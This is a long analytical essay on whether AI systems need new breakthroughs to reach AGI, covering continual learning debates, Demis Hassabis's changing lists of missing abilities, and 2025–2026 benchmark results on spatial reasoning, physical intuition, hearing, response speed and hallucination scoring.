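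The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a company might teach common skills once, centrally, which is cheaper than having every copy of the model learn them for every customer. Patel accepts this for browsers and other widely used tools, but replies that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one workplace. He gives the example of a dinner conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this missed the point, because the biologist's laboratory prepares its slides in its own way and her next small task will be different. He argues that nobody will build a training pipeline for each of these tasks,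 whereas a human worker can learn them without one.

A developer can close a gap on the scorecard Khoja and Hiscott use by training for it, because the scorecard lists it in advance. Patel describes needs that nobody can list in advance, which is why he treats continual learning as more than one item among ten.

### A breakthrough that comes in pieces

In both essays, Patel expected continual learning to develop gradually rather than be solved all at once. In June he expected the companies to release a broken early version first, because competition pushes them to ship whatever they have. In December he compared continual learning with in-context learning. With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI showed that a language model could pick up a task from a few examples in its context window. That was a real discovery, but developers were still extending it five years later. Patel expected continual learning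 to also need years of work between the first version and human-level performance.

If so, "breakthrough" covers both the first demonstration and the long improvement that follows. Khoja and Hiscott take o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, as their standard breakthrough, and its history can support either a short or a long estimate of how long such an advance takes. Patel points out that about two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, although the central idea, rewarding a model for solving mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer can check, seems simple in hindsight. Mowshowitz replies that most of the two years went on having the idea and committing to it, and that turning a working idea into a finished system took roughly four months. He guesses that an innovation of about that size would let models do basically what people do when they learn at work, very close to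 Khoja and Hiscott's verdict. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought the limitation might hold until someone finds "a magic trick" and then vanish.

Patel does think the effects would be enormous. Copies of one model could work in thousands of different jobs and pool what they learned, so a single system would in effect learn every job at once. He suggests that such a system might become superintelligent without any further advance in its algorithms. That would be a stronger form of the one-breakthrough thesis than Khoja and Hiscott's, because the new ability would itself close many of the other gaps. But pooling has limits. Patel says the millionth copy to work as a consultant will probably see little that the others missed. And if the model misreads charts, its copies would pool those errors too.

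He also doubts that solving continual learning would be enough for AGI. He had once thought that general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning would be enough, but by the end of 2025 models had made great progress on all three and still couldn't do most office work. He predicts that by 2030 the laboratories will have made significant progress on continual learning, and he will be saying that AGI also needs "X, Y, and Z". Past surprises make this a reasonable inference, but they can't show which capabilities will turn out to be missing.

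### Whether better context would be enough

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, disagrees with Patel and thinks that continual learning as Patel describes it is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". Models already pick up subtle cues very quickly from the material they are given, he says, but people rarely give them the relevant material. At his request, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro estimated that everything published in the newsletter came to only 500,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). Some context windows in 2025 could already hold that much, but he admits that he had never tried giving a model all of it. He doesn't know of anyone who has put all the relevant background to their job into a form that a model can easily read.

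Lambert's remedy is memory that carries over between conversations, connections to a user's email and documents, and reasoning models that search all of this before they answer. He expected tools for managing this material to improve in 2026, and thought 2027 was a reasonable guess for when the result would feel like rapid adaptation. He doesn't mind that the mechanism would be nothing like human learning, since aircraft engineers got from the Wright brothers' machine to the Boeing 737 without replicating a bird. In Khoja and Hiscott's terms, he treats continual learning as business as usual rather than a breakthrough, which would leave no breakthroughs on the list.

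However, Lambert's system might still get zero for storage on their scorecard, because a large store of retrieved documents counts as a capability contortion. Under OpenAI's economic definition, the same system could count in full if it did the work. So Lambert and Khoja could agree on everything a new product did and still disagree about whether it had closed the gap.

The practical question is whether everything a worker learns will fit in the context window. Text fits far more easily than video. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, discussed video in an April 2026 interview at the startup investor Y Combinator. According to the transcript in StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026), he said a million tokens hold only about 20 minutes of live video if the system simply records everything. At that rate, an eight-hour working day would take 24 million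 tokens. He added that a larger window would not solve the problem, because finding the one detail that matters for the present decision also takes resources. Hassabis accepted his interviewer's description of present methods as "duct tape".

Lambert would presumably answer that a good system would keep what matters and wouldn't need to store the raw video. But deciding what matters before anyone knows what Friday's report will need is a large part of what Patel means by learning. Separately from his dispute with Patel, Lambert concedes that his kind of continual learning may not bring the raw intelligence and autonomy that lab heads call superintelligence. For something like new biological research, he says, models will have to learn from scratch how to act over many steps, because the internet has no ready-made examples.

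### Hassabis's lists of missing abilities

Hassabis has made the most prominent statements of the many-gaps view, and he has kept revising them. He ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, when, according to *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026), he became its chair and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Over time, the missing abilities he lists have changed less than his estimate of how hard they are.

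In a January 2026 interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis said that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs". He mentioned continual learning, better memory, context windows that keep only what is important, and better long-term reasoning and planning. Asked how to solve continual learning, he said that ideally the model itself would change over time, but that nobody had yet worked out how to do this. He said scaling up existing ideas might be enough for everything he had mentioned, but if pressed he would bet that it would not.

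Later in the same interview, Hassabis added to the list. He wants AGI to have all the cognitive abilities that people have, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. It would have to come up with a theory as new as general relativity, or a new kind of art as Picasso did; proving a conjecture would not be enough. He also included physical intelligence, the control of the body that athletes show. He called world models essential because a system that can imagine how events will unfold can plan in the real world over long periods. His example of such planning was a student who spends four years on a degree to have a better job in ten years.

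These additions undermine the premise that the scorecard's list of gaps is complete. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skill, and their standard is a well-educated adult, who doesn't need to be able to found a school of painting. Their memory tests run for days, while Hassabis's example is a student who plans for a decade. This doesn't show that Khoja and Hiscott misjudged the gaps they examined, but a model could meet their definition and still be far from meeting Hassabis's.

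By April Hassabis had shortened the list. In the StationLM transcript, he named continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, and consistency as unsolved problems, and said that AGI would require all of them. Consistency means not failing at easy things while succeeding at hard ones. When he plays chess against Google's model Gemini and reads its reasoning, he sometimes sees it identify a move as a blunder, fail to find a better one and play the blunder anyway. He thought that one or two tweaks might be enough to fix this inconsistency. Khoja and Hiscott's engine has to avoid the same kind of failure, and no single score on their card would show it.

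Hassabis's odds had changed too. In April he put it at about 50-50 whether one or two big ideas were still missing or whether incremental innovation on existing techniques would be enough. The second possibility is more optimistic than Khoja and Hiscott's view because it needs no breakthrough, while the first allows for two, which may be larger than the one Khoja and Hiscott have in mind. TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, a summary of another interview, reports him asking for "one or two more transformer-level breakthroughs", and the pretrained Transformer is Khoja and Hiscott's own example of a paradigm shift. Stellar Moments' summary of a Bloomberg interview puts the number at fewer than five. Both accounts are second-hand, so their exact wording deserves little weight, but they suggest that his count depends on the day and the question.

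The items on Hassabis's lists overlap, so counting them doesn't show how many breakthroughs he thinks are needed. The forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* notes that he sometimes seems to use "long-term memory" and "continual learning" interchangeably. Long-term planning probably depends on both, and on world models as well. A list of seven missing abilities could therefore reflect only two missing ideas, which seems to be roughly what he believes. He differs from Khoja and Hiscott more in how big he thinks the breakthroughs must be, and in how much he expects of AGI, than in how many breakthroughs he thinks are needed.

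Hassabis's forecasts have changed much faster than his lists of remaining gaps. According to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), he thought in December 2025 that AGI could still be five to ten years away, but by May 2026 he was suggesting 2030 or possibly sooner. At Stanford that May, in a conversation McDowell (2026) published in June, he gave 2030 plus or minus a year. He said that no single thing had made him more confident, and that several technologies he had expected later were arriving together. This gives some support to the view that the gaps tend to close as a group.

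In October Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal*'s magazine that AGI was two to three years away. His standard was still high. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis wants human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and proposed an "Einstein Test" for it. 24matins links his confidence partly to progress with agents, and still counts continual learning, memory and reasoning among the obstacles. If the obstacles are the same and the date is much closer, he presumably thinks they are easier to overcome than he did in January. His tone also explains some of the change, since he has acknowledged sounding more urgent so that governments, economists and the public will take the prospect of AGI seriously.

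## Vision, physical intuition and visual working memory

Khoja and Hiscott cited SPACE for their verdict on visual reasoning, IntPhys 2 for physical intuition and MindCube for visual working memory, so readers can check these verdicts against later results more directly than most of the others. GPT-5 lost 9 points on vision and visual working memory together, and Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to recover all of them.

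### How a model takes in a picture

A language model can process a picture only after it has been converted into tokens, as text is. Usually, software first cuts the image into a grid of small squares called patches. If each patch is 16 pixels wide, an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels yields 64 rows of 64 patches, or 4,096 in total. A neural network called a visual encoder turns each patch into a long list of numbers that represents its content and position. Another layer converts these lists to the format of the model's word tokens, often merging neighbouring patches to save computation. The language model then processes both kinds of token in the same way. Video is handled similarly, but the software first selects a limited number of frames.

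Encoders are good at naming objects partly because developers often train them to match pictures with their captions. A caption such as "a dog on a sofa" names the things in the picture but rarely gives the number of cushions or the direction the dog is facing. The encoder can therefore match captions well while losing those details, and the language model cannot recover them. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2024) cites research on pairs of pictures that differ in details the encoder loses, so that the same question has opposite answers for the two pictures.

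Khoja and Hiscott compare the vision of older models to that of a person who sees a picture for a fraction of a second. The person could name the main objects but would not have time to count them or imagine them from behind. Counting requires several looks and a memory of which objects have already been counted. Mental rotation requires an idea of the whole shape, though the picture shows only one side. To judge whether a video is physically possible, a viewer has to remember, for example, a ball that has rolled behind a wall and know where it should come out. Captions rarely describe these things.

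### Three tests and their 2025 scores

Ramakrishnan and colleagues at Apple adapted SPACE's 15 tasks from research on how people and animals navigate and visualize objects. In the perspective-taking task, the model sees a picture of several objects, such as a bat, a book and an apple. It has to imagine standing next to the bat, facing the book, and choose the direction of the apple from four options. People got 80% right and GPT-4o got 26.5%, while guessing would give 25%.

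Most of the tasks also have a text version that replaces the picture with characters on a grid, which helps to separate seeing from reasoning. In one memory task, blocks light up in turn and the model has to give the order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 56.5% with pictures and 97.5% with text, so most of its trouble was in seeing. Text helped much less on mental rotation, where the model scored 29.9% with pictures and 37.5% with text, even though the text version used flat shapes and people scored 90% on it.

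More recent models show the same mixture. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) described scenes entirely in words. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 59.5%, and no model reached 10% on working out a map of the scene. Khoja and Hiscott attributed most errors on picture puzzles to perception, but better perception would not fix the errors models make when there is no picture.

On part of SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5, released 15 months later, scored 70.8%, compared with 88.9% for people. The human figure equals the average for the eight multiple-choice picture tasks about objects and small layouts, so the subset was probably those eight. If so, it left out the navigation tasks, which were among the hardest. In these, the model watches a walk through an environment and then has to retrace the route or find a shortcut. GPT-4o scored 6.4 out of 100 for finding shortcuts from a first-person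 view, on a scale that penalises detours. The rise to 70.8% does not show whether GPT-5 was any better at that.

MindCube tests whether a model can combine several photographs into one layout. *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a plant photographed from different sides. The model has to work out that a tissue box and hand sanitizer are behind the plant in a photograph that doesn't show them. Hendrycks and colleagues call this ability spatial navigation memory and count it as one of four parts of visual working memory. The others are remembering a set of images, applying a series of changes to an image, and answering questions about a long video.

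Khoja and Hiscott reported 38.8% for GPT-4o and 59.7% for GPT-5, but Wang and colleagues' own table gives GPT-5 47.6%. The table's breakdown shows that GPT-5 could combine views from a fixed position, scoring 93.3% when the camera only turned on the spot, but could barely handle a change of position. When the camera moved around a central object with others beside it, GPT-5 scored 34.2%, and guessing would have given about 32%.

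*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses short videos made with a game engine. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick obstacle is in the way, the ball should hit it and change course, and rolling straight through is impossible. Without the obstacle, the ball should roll straight on, and a sudden change of course is impossible. Each set of four videos shows both movements in both settings, so a model can't succeed by learning that certain movements look odd.

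By majority vote, people judged 96.4% of the videos correctly. The best chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Its score is generous because Bordes and colleagues took each model's best result from several runs.

### Scores since 2025

OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives no score for any of the three tests. *SpatialBrain* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several slightly older models on 1,050 MindCube questions. GPT-5.5 scored 74.3%, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.2%, possibly in part because missing and refused answers counted as wrong. *Spatial-TTT* (2026) gives a human score of 94.5% on a diagnostic subset. Ten-point differences between papers mean little here, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 63.9% in *Spatial-TTT* and 75.1% in *World2Mind* (2026).

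Researchers have also published harder tests with human scores. The tasks in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) require looking repeatedly, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) covers a broad range of spatial questions, and *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) focuses on a task that requires mental visualisation. The table gives each paper's highest score for a general-purpose model answering in text without extra tools.

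| What the model has to do | Source | Model | Score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infer a layout from several photographs | Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 74.3% | 94.5% |
| Answer varied spatial questions | *Show, Don't Tell* | GPT-5.4 | 61.0% | 87.8% |
| Visualise shapes mentally | *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* | GPT-5.2 | 50.0% | 79.2% |
| Count and scan | *An Exam for Active Observers* | GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 96.1% |

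GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of counting and scanning task, and Claude Fable 5 scored only 3.5% overall. The human figure comes from just three people, but all of them scored above 94%, so testing more people would be unlikely to change it much. GPT-6 Astra came out about two months later, so 10.6% may no longer be close to the best score a model can get.

Astra improved on some types of images that Khoja and Hiscott described as difficult for models, such as screenshots and schematics. OpenAI reports a score of 92.7% for finding items in detailed screenshots, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores also rose from 83.3% to 95.9% on a computer-aided design benchmark, and from 0.19 to 0.84 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for transcribing printed string quartets.

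Astra's results on ordinary scenes are less dramatic. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) put the same 500 spatial questions to several generations of models. GPT-4o got 53.6% right, GPT-5 65.8% and Astra 71.8%, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, got 74.2%. The improvement from GPT-4o to Astra was also uneven, with accuracy rising from 28% to 72% on rotation questions but only from 18% to 27% on distance questions.

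*FlowBench* (2026) gives a more favourable result. Models see a picture of a real scene and answer questions about how it would look after a change. Astra scored 93.0% when it could see the outcome and 89.9%, only about three points lower, when it had to predict how the scene would look. On simulated scenes, oddly, it scored slightly lower when it could see the outcome than when it had to predict it.

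A model that answers spatial questions well may still fail to use that ability in a longer task. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on robotics questions and tasks. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest on spatial reasoning with 71.6%, followed by Astra with 69.4% and Qwen-Max with 68.9%. Astra completed 80.3% of the planning tasks, which require a model to choose actions and check that every condition of the goal holds, while Qwen-Max completed only 36.9%.

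### What produced the gains

Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the improvement from GPT-4o to Astra came from larger models and how much from better data or longer training. OpenAI credits Astra to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Astra achieved its screenshot score without tools for zooming in or running code, so such tools can't explain that score.

Experiments on smaller models separate the causes better. Wang and colleagues tested a model with 3 billion weights, which initially scored 37.8% on MindCube. Giving it extra views between the photographs made almost no difference, and giving it a correct map of the scene lowered the score to 32.0%. Training it on worked examples to draw its own map and reason from it raised the score to 57.8%, and reinforcement learning then brought it to 61.3%. Evidently, a map was less useful to the model than training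 in how to use one.

Training of this kind can also raise a benchmark score without producing much general ability. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, ACE-Brain, a specialised model with 8 billion weights, scored 86.3% on MindCube, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.2%. On OmniSpatial, a broader test, ACE-Brain scored 41.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68.3%. *Show, Don't Tell* also found that specialised models improved at selected skills but fell short on the wider range. A high MindCube score in a future model may therefore be weaker evidence about visual memory than it looks.

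Tools also made a large difference on MindCube. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol software that combines the photographs into a three-dimensional record of the scene, a library of spatial procedures, and a controller that chooses between them. Its score rose from 67.2% to 87.6%, and removing any one of the three parts lowered the score by 9 to 12 points. But on the four other tests, the gains ranged from zero to about 3 points. The mapping tool in *World2Mind* raised Gemini 3 Pro's MindCube score by 6.5 points. Hendrycks and colleagues might count an external map as a capability contortion.

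Written reasoning can sometimes take the place of a mental picture. On questions in *FlowBench* that could be solved by listing objects and distances, Claude Fable 5.1 with maximum reasoning was as accurate as when it was shown the outcome. On questions about left and right, which object was closer, and which was in front, it scored 3 to 7 points lower than when shown the outcome. Long reasoning is not always enough, though. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged almost 43,000 tokens per answer on the cube puzzles in *PolyComp* (2026) and got half of them right, when guessing would give a quarter.

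The evidence on visual reasoning and layout memory mostly favours Khoja and Hiscott, because targeted training, tools and longer reasoning are all known methods. It doesn't show that these methods will bring a general model to human level, and the counting and scanning result is a good reason to doubt that they will.

### LeCun's case for a different kind of training

Yann LeCun's objection is strongest for physical intuition. He argues that a system needs a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next, and that predicting words or pixels is a poor way to learn one. A video of a street contains many details that nobody could predict, such as the exact flicker of each leaf, and a network that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on them.

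LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. During training, the software hides part of a video. One network turns the visible part into an abstract representation, and a second network uses that to predict the representation of the hidden part. Training compares this prediction with the hidden part's actual representation, not its pixels, so the system can leave out flicker and keep the path of a ball. Some versions also take an action as input, so they can predict the results of several possible actions and pick the best, which is how he wants machines to plan.

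Researchers treat a large prediction error as surprise, so a model passes if its error is larger for the impossible video than for the possible one. V-JEPA, built at Meta while LeCun worked there, scored 98.3% on the original IntPhys, which had simple, unrealistic scenes. A model that predicted pixels scored 59.4%. On IntPhys 2, which has realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer, V-JEPA dropped to 53.8%, and its successor, V-JEPA 2, reached 57.5%.

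Research in 2026 has not found a clear lead for JEPA. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, trained a simple classifier to read the answer from each model's internal representations. On IntPhys 2, the classifier got 57.9% right with V-JEPA 2 and 49.2% with a model that predicts pixels. The two models differ in design and training, so the advantage may not come from JEPA. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) used a similar approach and found that every model scored between about 55% and 68%, with ordinary video generators doing as well as V-JEPA 2.

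*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports a much better result for V-JEPA 2, 78.4%, using a more flexible classifier. In the same comparison, a pixel-predicting model scored 76.5% and the newer V-JEPA 2.1 scored only 60.8%. All the scores are multiples of 1/51, which suggests that the test had only 51 items and that V-JEPA 2 beat the pixel-predicting model by one answer.

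Hristov and colleagues also tested whether prediction error measures surprise. They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap, and in each case the ball either stopped at platform height or kept falling. If error measured surprise, it would be higher when the ball fell through the platform or stopped over the gap. But in both settings, V-JEPA 2's error was higher on average when the ball stopped. A fixed threshold for surprise wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos as impossible.

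The versions that take actions as input did better. When Hristov and colleagues gave three such models an action that didn't match what followed, prediction error rose in all three. A system needs this sensitivity to plan by comparing actions. Adding other data also brings small gains. *Time-JEPA* (2026) trained a version on video and physical measurements over time, which scored 57.8% on another test of telling possible events from impossible ones, compared with 55.6% for video alone.

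These results don't refute LeCun, because the V-JEPA models are tiny compared with leading chatbots and his method may need far more data and computing power. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported in late 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would pursue alternatives to language models. But his programme has not yet closed the gap that he says language models cannot close. Khoja and Hiscott's forecast for physical intuition is just as unproven. General models may have improved at IntPhys 2 since 2025, but gains on screenshots and room layouts can't establish that.

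### Whether learning after release played a part

The improvements from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and Astra came with new models trained before release. Wang and colleagues' gains also came from ordinary training. Two other systems come closer to continual learning.

Zhou and colleagues' system records the type of question in each completed task, which tools the model used, what failed and how much it cost. The model can draw on those records in later tasks, while its weights stay fixed. The 20-point gain on MindCube may not come from this experience, because the system starts with a set of tools and procedures, and the main results don't include the same system with its starting records frozen. In an earlier trial with GPT-5.5, hints retrieved from past tasks improved neither overall accuracy nor cost. Zhou and colleagues say their evidence shows that the system stores and uses experience, not that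 experience makes it better in general.

*Spatial-TTT* goes further and changes some of the model's weights while it is in use, a technique called test-time training. It scored 76.2% on MindCube's diagnostic subset, 12 points above the paper's figure for Gemini 3 Pro. The two models differ in much besides the weight updates, so the comparison doesn't show how much the updates contributed. Each MindCube question also concerns a single scene, so a system can answer them all without retaining anything between scenes, let alone for the two days that the AGI scorecard's storage tests require.

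## Hearing, response speed and false recall

GPT-5 lost 17 points on sound, speed and hallucination, nearly twice as many as it lost on vision and visual working memory. Khoja and Hiscott expected companies to recover all 17 with known methods once they gave the work enough priority.

### What a transcript leaves out

Hendrycks and colleagues measure speech recognition, the largest part of the hearing score, by word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, adds or leaves out, as a share of the words spoken. GPT-5 earned all 4 points by matching or beating the human error rate, which they put at 5.83% on clear recordings and 12.69% on harder ones. It also earned 2 of the 3 points for voice, presumably the 2 for natural-sounding speech. The remaining point is for keeping up a conversation without long delays or too many interruptions.

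GPT-5 scored zero on the remaining hearing tests, which are worth one point each. The first covers phonetic coding, the ability to hear and manipulate the separate sounds in words, such as saying "glint" without the "l" or judging whether the invented words "tref" and "gref" rhyme. The others cover rhythm, such as telling whether two drum patterns match, and musical judgement, such as picking the higher of two notes. GPT-5 also scored 0 out of 2 for auditory working memory. In one of those tests, the model hears several voices and has to say whether a further voice was among them. In another, it speaks a sentence and then repeats it in a deeper voice, as a question.

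A pipeline of three programs could earn the same six hearing points as GPT-5. The first transcribes the user's speech, the second, a language model, writes a reply to the transcript, and the third reads the reply aloud. This lets a voice assistant use the strongest language model available, but that model receives only words. If the manager who wanted the April rule says "Great, January again", the transcript looks like praise. The transcript also omits pitch, rhythm and the sound of the speaker's voice, so a better language model still couldn't compare two drum patterns.

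In a speech-to-speech model, an encoder converts sound directly into a form the language model can process, much as a visual encoder does with patches of a picture, and the model replies in sound. Thebaud, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPEARBench* that this preserves emotion, style and timing that a transcript may lose.

Skills learned from text don't always carry over to sound. *RAIL* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested audio models whose underlying language models had similar training in mathematics, and some did much worse than others when the numbers came from audio. One strong model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, solved 98% of the mathematics problems in the audio test but only 54% of the counting questions, perhaps because counting depends more on hearing and less on words.

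*Context Spanning* (2026) describes a compromise that connects a speech model to a separate language model. The combined system still has trouble with conversations where one turn depends on another.

### How well models hear

High scores on older audio tests are weak evidence of hearing. *AuDiR* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the sound with machine-written captions. Scores fell by only 5.9% on MMAU and 9.0% on MMAR, two older tests, but by more than 30% on STAR-Bench, a newer test of reasoning about space, time and physical events in sound.

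Jin and colleagues' test is closer to the AGI scorecard because it is also based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. They tested 26 audio models on 32 skills and compared them with 24 people on a smaller set of up to 20 questions per skill. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.8% overall, compared with 63.3% for people, but the overall score covers reasoning and general knowledge as well as hearing. The table gives the results for the seven hearing skills and two kinds of auditory memory.

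| Skill | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best score by any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling speech sounds apart | 88.5% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Coping with distorted sound | 70.3% | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Phonetic coding | 54.2% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| Judging rhythm | 75.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Musical judgement | 59.2% | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| Absolute pitch | 45.2% | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Locating a sound | 54.8% | 47.1% | 47.1% |
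| **Average of the seven hearing skills** | **64.0%** | **61.0%** | **61.0%** |
| Keeping track of a changing spoken list | 56.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Remembering sound patterns other than words | 53.2% | 45.0% | 45.0% |

The 3-point difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and people on the seven hearing skills is about four questions out of 130, so it could be chance. The human scores also depend on the listening rules. Jin and colleagues told people to play each clip only once, while *SonicBench* (2026), another test that compares models with people, had its three listeners hear every clip three times.

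Models do well when most of the answer is in the words. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes in following a spoken list as the speaker added, removed and moved items, which people found hard. But no model matched people at remembering sound patterns, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about half as high as people on phonetic coding, which in this test meant separating overlapping speech sounds. The scorecard tests auditory working memory with voices, tones and sound effects, so following a spoken list would probably not earn those 2 points.

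These results give some support to the idea that hearing mainly needs more attention from the large companies. On the full set of questions, three models, all with under 9 billion weights, each beat Gemini 3.1 Pro at a different skill. Step-Audio 2 Mini scored 47% on phonetic coding against Gemini's 41%, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 75% on musical judgement against 68%, and DIFFA-2 scored 53% on absolute pitch against 50%. Jin and colleagues think the design of the audio encoder explains part of this. If so, the large companies still have known methods to try, as Khoja and Hiscott inferred from Sesame AI's success. But no model in the test led on all three skills, so someone still has to combine the improvements.

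### Keeping up a conversation

The missing point for natural conversation depends on timing as well as sound. Thebaud and colleagues played the questions from 5,419 recorded two-person exchanges to seven speech models and compared the models' answers with the original human ones. People began to answer after 742 milliseconds on average, while the models' averages ranged from 959 to 2,724 milliseconds.

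OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 started talking before the other speaker had finished in 23.6% of exchanges, compared with 33.8% for people. Four of the other models never interrupted. The models also responded less than people did to the other speaker's mood. When the person asking sounded excited, human answers tended to sound excited too, with a correlation of 0.53 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). The highest correlation for any model was 0.25. Software judged the emotions, so these judgements are rougher than a listener's would be.

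In spoken conversation, a model must judge when to reply as well as reply quickly, because a short silence may mean the speaker has finished or is only looking for a word. *D2* (2026) adapts turn-taking models to listen and speak at the same time. One of its models replied in about half a second but stayed silent during only 21.3% of users' pauses. A rival system stayed silent during 72.2% of pauses but took more than five seconds to reply.

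*Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) found the same trade-off within a single design. Adding recorded conversations to the training data made the model quicker to reply but worse at waiting. Systems also have to recognise when a listener doesn't want a turn. *TurnBench* (2026) tested 14 systems and found that they falsely reported interruptions most often in casual conversation, where listeners make small noises of agreement.

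A strong 2026 model would probably earn the scorecard's point for musical judgement, and a lenient tester might also give it the point for conversation. It would most likely still miss the points for phonetic coding, rhythm and at least part of auditory working memory. Known methods have therefore narrowed the gap in hearing but not closed it, and nothing in these results suggests that closing the rest needs a breakthrough.

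### Why a fast writer scored 3 out of 10 for speed

Hendrycks and colleagues divide speed into ten tests, each worth 1 point, and a model passes a test by matching the average well-educated adult. GPT-5 passed reading, writing and simple arithmetic. It writes faster than any person, but the writing test is still worth only 1 point. It failed the other seven tests, which were scanning for a target, comparing two things, four tests of quick reactions and judgements, and moving a mouse.

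Most of these tests depend on how soon a model responds rather than how fast it writes once it has started. In one, a tester talks and the model has to say "beep" every time it hears the letter Q. A model that waits for the recording to end fails, however quickly it produces text. In the mouse test, the model draws as many rough circles as it can in 30 seconds. An AI agent usually controls a computer by taking a screenshot, processing it, choosing an action and taking another screenshot to see what happened. Even at two or three seconds a round, this is much slower than a person using a mouse.

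Time spent reasoning also counts. GPT-5 failed even the tests that need only text, such as saying whether 5.11 or 5.9 is larger. It often took a long time to answer in its thinking mode, and Khoja and Hiscott say it sometimes used that mode for questions that needed little thought. A developer could recover some of these points by turning reasoning off for easy questions, but making the model see and click faster would take more work.

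Computer use has become faster since then. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer tasks for agents that gives partial credit for unfinished work, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in simulations by OpenAI and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, 47% less than Sol's 75 or so. On Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, Astra with an updated harness finished tasks 1.9 times as fast as Sol users were used to. Speed also depends partly on what customers will pay, because OpenAI sells access to a mode that runs Astra up to twice as fast for twice the price.

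These gains fit the forecast of steady progress with known methods. They don't show how many of the 7 missing points Astra would earn, because they are relative to another model rather than to a person, as the scorecard requires. OpenAI doesn't report how long people take on the OSWorld tasks. An agent can also finish sooner by taking fewer mistaken steps, even if each click is still slow.

Even comparing models with each other is difficult, because delays depend on servers and networks as well as on the model. Jin and colleagues therefore counted reasoning tokens instead of seconds in their tests of quick responses. The closest thing to a direct speed comparison with people comes from conversation, where the fastest model that Thebaud and colleagues timed was about a fifth of a second slower than the human average. This suggests that the gap in spoken replies is small, but the gap in mouse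 control could still be large.

### Hallucination and the choice to answer

The scorecard's 4 points for avoiding false recall are based on SimpleQA, an OpenAI test made up of very specific questions. A model can answer correctly, answer incorrectly or decline to answer. According to Khoja and Hiscott, GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions in 2025, far above the 5% limit for a pass.

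A model can lower its hallucination rate by learning more or by declining more questions. Suppose it has learned the answers to 600 out of 1,000 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it answers everything, it gets 640 right and 360 wrong, a hallucination rate of 36%. If it declines the 400 questions it would have to guess, the rate falls to zero, but it gives 40 fewer correct answers. Real models cannot separate learned answers from guesses this reliably, so a model that declines often enough to avoid nearly all errors will also withhold some correct answers.

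Whether guessing pays depends on how the developer marks the answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 mark, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k marks. If the model has a probability p of being right, the average result of answering is:

p − k(1 − p)

The expected score from guessing is greater than zero only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than k / (1 + k), where k is the number of marks lost for a wrong answer. With no penalty, k is 0 and every guess is worth making. If a wrong answer loses 1 mark, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and if it loses 9 marks, only when it is more than 90% sure. Developers who train or rank models only by the number of right answers therefore reward guessing. They can change that without new science, although users may not like a model that keeps saying it doesn't know.

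A model could meet the pass mark by declining every question, because its hallucination rate would be zero. To make this harder, Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest questions with false premises, such as one about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign. A good answer points out that there was no such campaign.

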